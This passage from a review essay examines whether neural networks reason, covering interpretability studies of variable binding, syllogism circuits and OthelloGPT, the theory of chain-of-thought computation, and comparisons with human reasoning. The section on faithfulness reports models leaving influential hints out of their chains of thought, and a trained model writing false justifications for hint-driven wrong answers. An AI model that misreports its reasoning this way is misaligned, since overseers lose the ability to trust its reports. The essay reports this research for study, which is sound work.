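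Li and Webb also removed several features of transformers that might help with symbols, and then attention itself, which left a plain layered network like those of the 1980s. This network had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. How it represents and applies the roles is still unknown.

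These results help explain why Lake and Baroni's network, which had varied training, handled new combinations much better than the Arizona State models did. We would expect this difference if variety in training is what makes general procedures useful to a network.

Still, the task was artificial and the networks were small, with 17 million to 94 million weights. They also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They formed symbol abstraction heads but not induction and retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors for the two query words until the right one was in position to become the output. Li and Webb suspect that a greater variety of rules would produce the missing heads. Until someone shows this, the experiment is better evidence about how roles form than about how large models use them.

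### Following a chain of variables

The ABA task requires only one comparison per example. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task with longer chains. Their transformer, which had 38 million weights, read short programs and had to give the value of one variable. In a shortened version, the program might be:

- b = 8
- k = 3
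- q = b
- z = q
- What is z?

The answer is 8, because z equals q, q equals b, and b equals 8. The line about k is a distraction. The real programs had 16 such lines, and up to four of them could form the chain. As in the argument about Mary and Michael, the network has to connect statements through the terms they share.

The network learned this in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent, mainly because it gave the number on the first line, which was often correct because long chains tended to begin there. Much later its accuracy jumped again, and it eventually solved more than 99.9 per cent of new programs.

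Wu and colleagues traced the final method by copying activity from a second program whose chain started with a different number. In the example, the information about the 8 would move to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. Successive steps happened in successive layers, and one attention head took part in two of them. The network also kept names and numbers in separate parts of its activity. The answer changed as predicted 92 per cent of the time when they exchanged only the part for numbers, and 87 per cent of the time when they exchanged only the part for names.

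This step meets Shea's standard for not depending on particular contents, because the same mechanism handles any letters and digits. But the network also kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the network usually moved the number directly to the end of the program instead of along the chain. It used the general mechanism when the shortcut would have failed. So a network that is right almost every time can be using a rule on some problems and a shortcut on others, and we can't tell which from its score.

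### How language models keep facts apart

Language models face a similar problem when a text mentions several people. If the text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bill lives in Rome, a model has to avoid mixing up the cities. According to Wu and colleagues, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found the same solution in every sufficiently large model of two families, Pythia and LLaMA. The model adds one vector, a "binding ID", to its representations of both Ann and Paris, and a different one to its representations of Bill and Rome. To answer where Ann lives, it finds the city with the same ID as Ann. If this is right, swapping the IDs of Ann and Bill should make the model answer that Ann lives in Rome.

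Li and Webb found signs of the same mechanism in their small networks, using problems such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The flip rate was 100 per cent in both the transformer and the plain network, but it fell to 44 per cent when every word had a fixed role in training.

Smolensky, who proposed tensor products as a way to bind things to roles, also helped test whether networks learn to do something equivalent by themselves. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted a tensor-product formula to a network's internal vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the ones the formula produced and ran the rest of the network.

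They started with ten networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the formula gave each letter a role based on its position from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the correct list at least 99.98 per cent of the time. When it recorded only which letters were present, the method failed. Such a formula doesn't fit just any network, because it imposes strict relations between vectors. For instance, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy

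QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

The Q in first place and the S in second place cancel out, which leaves V, M and Z. There would be no reason to expect this equation to hold in a network that stored every list as a single unit.

McCoy and colleagues report that the method also works on seven large language models. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, it works for arithmetic, logic, code and ordinary sentences. The researchers gave this model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and then edited its internal vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as though it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also handled combinations it had not been fitted to, such as sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

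This makes it much harder to argue that language models have nothing like constituents. It also answers part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to Smolensky, since changing a constituent changes what the model does. But McCoy and colleagues studied how networks store structures, and they don't claim to know how the networks produce them. They also chose the possible roles in advance. And a model that stores a structure may not reason with it: it could represent "John is braver than Michael" with perfect constituents and still draw no conclusions from it.

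### Syllogisms and state capitals

Some studies have looked for the operation that draws a conclusion. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) examines syllogisms, such as "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C". It describes a circuit (a small part of the network responsible for a particular ability) that suppresses the repeated middle term, B, and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. According to the study, the circuit is necessary and sufficient for syllogisms stated in symbols, and similar circuits appear in models of different sizes and designs.

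When the syllogisms used ordinary words, the model's knowledge of the world interfered. A premise such as "all birds are fish" biases the model towards what it has learned about birds, regardless of what follows logically. People make similar errors. The model seems to have a general procedure that other parts of the network can override.

To count as tracking whether premises support a conclusion, a mechanism must respond to how the terms are arranged as well as ignore their content. In "All A are B; all C are B", the middle term is repeated, as it is in a valid syllogism, but nothing follows about whether all A are C. A circuit that only suppressed the repeated term and supplied the other one would draw a conclusion anyway, much as someone might wrongly treat "is the mother of" as transitive, like "is braver than".

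In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the model reached the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could instead have associated Dallas directly with Austin, since the two must often appear together in texts about Texas.

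Anthropic's researchers traced such steps by describing the model's activity in terms of features, patterns across many units that each correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of how these features affect one another. In the Dallas graph, features for "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin". The researchers also tested their graphs by changing features. In one case, described in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, they replaced the activity for "antonym" with activity for "synonym". The model then said "little" instead of "large" when asked for the opposite of "small".

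The Dallas example shows that a model can reach an answer through an intermediate result that it never writes down. It's less clear that the example shows a general rule. Each step might depend on a particular fact, like the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". The feature for "say a capital" suggests something more general, and checking that it combines with many different states in the same way would confirm this. Keller and Eisenmann also point out that the method requires a lot of manual labelling and works for only some types of prompt because many features have no clear interpretation.

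### A board made of local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves.

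Probes could read from OthelloGPT's activity whether each square of the board was empty, belonged to the player about to move, or belonged to the opponent. The network also used this information. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) showed that after a simple edit to the network's internal representation of the board, it predicted legal moves for the edited position almost perfectly.

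The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but according to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that the network works out the state of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules that each apply to particular situations. The network adds up the outputs of these rules, and the total is usually right. The researchers who found the local rules could not exclude a single general algorithm as well, but thought it unlikely.

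Editing the internal board worked almost perfectly, although the network probably had no uniform rule for computing the board. A successful intervention therefore shows that a network uses a variable, but not that it computes the variable's value by a general procedure. To show that, researchers have to trace the steps that produce the value, as Wu and colleagues did, and check that the same steps occur with different contents.

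The local rules may also be a sensible solution. Replaying a game of up to 60 moves takes many sequential steps, and this network has only eight layers, so checking many small patterns at once may work better. A network with a different design might learn a different method. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that a transformer trained on chess learned to look several moves ahead, but they know of no evidence that the Othello network does.

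### Whether this vindicates the classicists

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could think systematically only by implementing a system of symbols. Yang and colleagues see their results as support for the long-standing view that thought needs some form of symbol processing, but add that a network can learn it without having it built in. McCoy and colleagues likewise conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligence, because even systems that aren't designed around it come to use it.

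If a network implements symbols, a role should work the same way whatever fills it. Interventions should succeed equally well with any word, and any remaining errors should be unrelated to content, like faults in a computer's memory. The evidence so far doesn't fit these predictions well. In Llama3-70B, the roles kept traces of the words, and beliefs about the world disrupted the circuit for syllogisms. Classicists can reply that these are failures of performance, or that the experimenters' tools are imprecise. The second reply is reasonable for Wu and colleagues' experiment, because the parts of the activity they exchanged may not have exactly matched the network's own divisions. But imprecise tools don't explain why the syllogism circuit does worse when the conclusion is unbelievable.

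Li and Webb's results raise a different difficulty for classicism. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the architecture of the mind to explain why thought is always systematic. In these experiments, networks with the same architecture did or didn't form roles depending on their training data, and networks with very different architectures formed them from the same data. So even if a trained network contains symbols, its training explains why they are there.

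Connectionists can therefore accept that trained networks perform symbol-like operations, and explain them as approximations that networks learn when they help fit the training data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, develop a version of this view using the psychologist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. In their account, logic and grammar describe the problem, and a network approximates the solution by a procedure that need not be symbolic. They expect today's networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them.

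If this view is right, a network's roles will become cleaner as its training becomes more varied, but traces of content will remain, and shortcuts will survive wherever they work. Li and Webb's flip rates and the first-line shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network fit these predictions. The view's weakness is that almost anything counts as approximate. Even if a large model had perfectly abstract roles, a connectionist could call that a very good approximation. The view would be easier to test if its defenders specified how much content should remain after a given amount and variety of training.

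On permissive accounts of reasoning, we can say whether networks reason without choosing between these views. The networks of Wu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues apply general procedures to their representations, whether or not those procedures are exactly symbolic. Under Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter standard, we do have to choose. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether the mechanism for following variables meets that standard, because the answer depends on whether the network's vectors have sentence-like constituents and whether its rule would hold under a wide enough range of conditions.

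Sceptics about language models can accept all this for short programs and three-word patterns but deny that it tells us how large models handle real problems. They can also point out that many known circuits are fragile. Griffiths and colleagues mention one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It fails when the sentence structure changes slightly, though its parts often appear in other circuits. Sceptics would expect a model working on a long, unfamiliar problem to rely mostly on a collection of heuristics, as the Othello network does, and little on tidy circuits.

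The complaint about toy networks applies to the Othello network and to those of Wu and colleagues and Li and Webb, but not to Llama3-70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-OSS-20b. These three are general-purpose language models, although researchers gave them simple tasks. Outside researchers need public weights for this work, so most of what they know is about models much less capable than the current leaders.

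A more direct test would be to disable the heads that solve the ABA and ABB patterns in a large model, and then give it problems that look different, such as River Crossing. If those heads are part of a general ability to reason, the model should do much worse than it does when the same number of other heads are disabled. If the sceptics are right, it should do about equally well in both cases.

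## Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out steps that anyone can read, while rules inside a network have to be searched for. These steps look like the explicit moves from premises to conclusion that critics find missing in neural networks. But the text might not affect the answer, or it might affect the answer in a way that has nothing to do with what the text means.

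Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI treats a model's written steps as its reasoning. After one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous problem in geometry, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that people could look at its chain of thought for themselves. OpenAI had released only a summary, rewritten by two experts with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to test this claim. Most of the evidence comes from models whose full chain of thought is available.

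### Why writing adds computing power

Writing out steps lets a transformer do serial calculations too long for one pass through its layers. Within a pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, but a written result goes back in at the bottom layer. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that writes nothing can do only as many serial steps as its depth allows, while one that writes T tokens can do T steps.

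Suppose someone hides a ball under the second of five cups and swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 5, moves to 1, stays there, and ends at 3. A model that writes "5, 1, 1, 3" only has to combine the last position it wrote with the next swap. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that a transformer with just one or two layers can do this.

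A model that writes no steps needs a cleverer method. It can combine the swaps in pairs before it knows where the ball is. The first two swaps together send the cup at 1 to 5, the cup at 2 to 1, and the cup at 5 to 2. The last two send 1 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. Combining these results moves the ball from 2 to 1 and then to 3. Each round of combining halves the list, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, while the model's number of layers stays fixed.

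A mathematical shortcut avoids the extra rounds with three or four cups, but researchers usually assume that no such shortcut exists for five or more. More precisely, they assume that some problems in a class called NC¹ are outside a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold units, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units. NC¹ contains problems for which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into tracking five or more objects, so tracking them is as hard as anything in the class. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves a similar result for videos of the cup game.

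A shallow network could still beat chance by working out whether a series of rearrangements amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five items. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates that a circuit using this method would guess the whole arrangement correctly one time in 60.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a transformer gains from different amounts of writing:

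| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup game |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

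The gains in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching earlier tokens and ignores the rest. They also assume a small change to the way each layer rescales its input. The limits hold without these assumptions, but they assume that the network's numbers have only about log n digits. The claim that writing n tokens adds a new ability also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Merrill and Sabharwal show only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them.

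The theorem is about ever longer inputs, so it doesn't tell us when a particular model will need to write out its steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. Between one token and the next, the smallest can perform a chain of at most 4,490 elementary operations, and the largest at most 11,662. Most of these operations are tiny, such as adding two numbers, so a single step of reasoning might take many of them. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. Current models can therefore do a fair amount of serial work in one pass, but a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text.

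### Dots in place of words

Some of the benefit of extra tokens doesn't depend on what they mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million weights to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. With 12 numbers of three digits each, networks that answered immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Networks given a row of dots before the answer were right every time.

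The dots help because a transformer computes a separate vector at every position. One dot's vector can hold the sum of the first and second items, while another's holds the sum of the first and third. The next layer can check all these sums against the remaining items. But a dot is the same symbol whatever the network has computed, so no result returns to the bottom layer. Dots let a network do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence, so they can't replace the written positions in a long cup game.

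The networks learned to use dots only when their training also included examples with the sums of pairs written out. Worked examples in which each step depended on the last usually didn't help. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with dots.

Larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots or other filler between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. The gains were smaller on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", where Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27 to 36 per cent.

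Brauer and colleagues could read these calculations from the activity at the dots. In the questions about two numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, the activity still contained the two numbers but not the sum. In a simpler addition task, copying the activity at 100 dots from one problem into another made the model give the first problem's answer 13 per cent of the time.

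This is good evidence that models can perform several steps of a calculation without writing any of them. It also supports the distinction between doing more in parallel and doing more in sequence. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value appeared in its activity just before the position where it wrote that value. With dots, the values formed in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more positions.

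### Learning from the wrong steps

Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps have to be correct. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned from 500,000 mazes and their solutions. Others also saw a trace for each maze, a step-by-step record of how a standard search algorithm called A* explored it. For another set of networks, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

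| Training examples | Correct paths, mazes like those in training | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions with correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions with shuffled traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The gap was larger for networks trained on another type of maze. Those trained on shuffled traces solved 89 per cent of new mazes of that type, compared with 56 per cent for those trained on correct traces.

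Training on correct steps didn't guarantee that a network would write correct steps either. On the mazes that required the longest searches, only 52 per cent of a network's correct solutions followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised one network's accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati's group suggests that traces may help because they follow a consistent pattern, regardless of what they mean.

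A shuffled trace contains no information about the maze it accompanies, so training on these traces could not have taught the networks to record anything useful about the maze they were solving. The extra tokens probably helped the way dots do. However, every network then wrote out its path one move at a time, and later moves could build on those meaningful steps. The experiment is strong evidence that a network doesn't need a true record of a search to solve these mazes, but much weaker evidence about problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

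### How many steps affect the answer

Large reasoning models write in ordinary language, so researchers can't check their steps against an algorithm like A*. They can still change a step and see what happens. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step at a time, made the model answer straight after that step, and measured its confidence in the answer it had originally reached. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is its average effect:

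score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's confidence with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding values when the earlier steps are altered. If confidence falls from 90 to 80 per cent with the earlier steps intact and from 40 to 20 per cent with them altered, the score is 0.15. The researchers count a step as having minimal effect if it scores 0.005 or less.

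On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's written steps had minimal effect, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished chain of thought hardly reduced accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

These figures probably overstate how much of the text doesn't contribute to the answer. Early in a long solution, a model that has to answer at once may fail whether or not its latest step is right. The step then gets a low score even if later steps depend on it. Removing steps from a finished text has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may already contain the results. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by training a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 solutions with the low-scoring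 half of the steps removed. The model then wrote an average of 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88 per cent right, so about a third of its usual text was unnecessary on those problems.

How much the text matters also depends on the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced a test that cuts the text short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues applied this test to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and also trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activity. On a general test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text reached one. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions began near chance and improved as the text went on.

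When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as a probe could predict the answer with high confidence, they saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the recall test but only 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The models wrote phrases such as "aha", or went back on an earlier step, almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the expected answer. So a model may write pages of apparent deliberation about a fact it has already recalled, but on hard questions the written steps seem to help it reach the answer.

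### Reasons that the text leaves out

Even a useful chain of thought can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

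The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Often it wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic acknowledges that none of these questions was hard enough to require a chain of thought. A model might need to write down what it is relying on in order to solve a harder problem.

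Models sometimes justify an answer after the fact without any planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether the Salar is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first, it compared hemispheres, but for the second it wrote that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent.

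Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model did far better on one than on the other and its mistakes fitted a general bias towards "yes" or "no". By this measure, GPT-4o-mini justified its answers after the fact in 13 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking in 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. Probes detected part of the bias before the models began to write, which suggests it came before the argument. But changing the wording of a question may also change which facts a model recalls.

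The low rates for reasoning models don't conflict with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic measured how often a model mentions a known influence on its answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often a bias leads to contradictory answers. A model that rarely contradicts itself could still leave out much of what influences it.

### Tokens as the state of a calculation

If the written steps help a model but don't reliably explain its reasoning, we need another account of what they do. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that the steps carry the state of a calculation, meaning the information needed to continue it. They imagine a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private code,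 and leave out most of their mental work.

Their other example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones. For the sixth, it calculates

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

If the program prints only the numbers in the sequence, it needs the first five to calculate the sixth, but the output doesn't show how, because it leaves out the multiplication and addition. The printed numbers needn't even have their usual meaning. A program could add 10 to each number before printing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would print 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42 at the end.

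This account fits the cup game and the theorems about writing. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the proofs typically use the written tokens to track a machine's state and tape contents. The account fits the dots less well, since a row of dots records no results. The whiteboard comparison omits that a transformer's later layers can use what its earlier layers computed at previous positions. Levy and colleagues reply, in effect, that the network could recompute all of this from the tokens. That is true, but the next step still has more to work with than the words on the board.

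A text can also be both a state and an explanation. "5, 1, 1, 3" carries the ball's position forward and accurately records where the ball was. Levy and colleagues suggest that models trained on ordinary language may tend to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, since a private code would take extra work. Researchers can check this in a particular case by editing the text. If they change the third number to 4 before the final swap of positions 1 and 3, a model that treats the number as a position should answer 4.

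By permissive standards, a model that passes this test is reasoning. The text is only part of that reasoning, because the network still has to read each position and apply the next swap. The same is true of a person doing long multiplication on paper, as in the 1986 account.

### Reasoning without words

A network could also carry its state forward in vectors. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a "continuous" chain of thought, in which the model's final vector becomes its next input without first being converted into a token. The model can still work in sequence, because each result returns to the bottom layer, but it leaves no text to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this would drastically increase how much serial work a model can do without people seeing it, unless they learn to interpret the vectors.

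*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* examines another design, the looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it answers. A single layer can combine a series of rearrangements if it runs enough times, so such a network could play the cup game correctly without writing anything. It would be strange to deny that it reasons just because it writes nothing, since apes and people can reason silently too.

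### How well people report their reasons

People also misreport why they do things. The best-known evidence is in "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

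Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an earlier experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles Anthropic's. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. If they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, and many soon realised they could turn a cord into a pendulum and catch it. Fewer than a third of these participants acknowledged the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements with plausible theories about what usually influences people.

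Nobody takes this to show that people can't reason, so leaving out a hint can't show that a model doesn't reason either. However, the shoppers explained their choices after making them, while a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the text can contribute to the answer, as notes on paper do.

Maier's participants missed the hint's role in making them think of the pendulum, but they could still see why the pendulum would work, and that was a good reason to try it. Likewise, a chain of thought can contain a sound argument for an answer while leaving out what first suggested it.

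## How far the likeness to human brains goes

People and language models can both argue well for an answer without mentioning what first suggested it. This similarity in behaviour does not show whether a network reaches its conclusions by the same procedure as a brain, or learned to do so in the same way.

### Familiar content helps both

To reason as widely as a brain does, a network has to draw the conclusions its premises support in about as many kinds of case. Critics often object that language models do worse when a problem's content is strange, even if its logic is the same. But people do worse too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

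- Every student reads.
- Some readers write essays.
- So there are students who write essays.

This argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students, but many people call it valid. The flaw is easier to see if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", since few people believe that some students are professors. Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

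The psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choices are the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Even academic mathematicians have scored below 50 per cent.

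Many more people solve the problem when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The correct cards to check are "beer" and "16".

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of both types, along with simple comparisons such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". They tested people and several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models both did well on the comparisons, whatever the content. On the syllogisms, both were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. On the card problems, people did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15 per cent beat chance when the rule was realistic. The larger models generally did better than people, and were also more accurate when the rule was realistic.

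But people and models made different mistakes on the card problems. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, such as D and 3, while models more often picked a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. The difference was smaller under another way of scoring the models' answers, so it may not be fundamental.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the likeness. Models may have learned people's mistakes from the training text, or people and models may both have adapted to a world where most of what they encounter is believable, so relying on content usually helps. If the first explanation is right, the shared mistakes provide very little evidence about whether the procedures are alike. Training models on text with different content could help distinguish the explanations.

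Later work suggests that the likeness depends partly on how capable the model is and how much it writes. Lampinen and colleagues found similar content effects in some newer Gemini models, and beliefs about the world also interfered with the circuit for syllogisms. But *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports that another human-like weakness, giving the tempting but wrong answer to trick questions, disappeared in ChatGPT. The study used 150 such questions. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and fills a space in 60 days, and the task is to work out how long it took to fill half the space. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59.

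Writing out steps can also reduce content effects. It raised a strong model's accuracy on the card problems to a fairly high level even when the rules were arbitrary or used nonsense words. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) similarly reports that when models made choices, more reasoning made the strongest ones less sensitive to nudges, such as a preselected option, but not immune to them.

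People's reasoning is also sensitive to content, so the same sensitivity in a model doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. A model can also reason as widely as people do without sharing their mistakes.

### Time and tokens

If the same problems are hard for a model and for people, the two might also be solving them in a similar way. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT timed people on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC challenge took the most of each. An ARC problem involves working out how one coloured grid becomes another and applying the same change to a new grid. The other problems included syllogisms, judgements about causes, and transitive inferences like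 the one about Mary.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with people's response times. Within each kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between kinds of problem, it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven data points.

Almost any method takes longer on problems that need more steps. A mechanical calculator takes longer to add long numbers than short ones. In a published reply, Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that matching behaviour doesn't show that two systems share a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were claiming that the systems respond similarly to a problem's demands, not that they use similar algorithms.

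Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much effort a model makes. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem. The correlation across kinds of problem was about 0.89 at every setting. They concluded that models acquire a human-like allocation of effort during training, and that changing the setting later doesn't affect it.

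But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote about as much at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length of the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how more effort would affect the correlation.

The arithmetic results are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder sums, such as sums without and with carrying, the models wrote more for the harder ones. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This is hard to explain if the models just write at length about everything.

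An earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Hu and Wang describe, suggests that how a model learns also matters. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for models that had learned through reinforcement, but only 0.34 for smaller models trained to imitate those models' written steps. The smaller models produced similar-looking text but did not match it to the difficulty of the problem as people do.

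Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a difference between people and models that the correlations had hidden. Failures will look slow if people both take longer on hard problems and fail them more often, so Wang compared attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed. The estimates for the judgements about causes pointed the same way.

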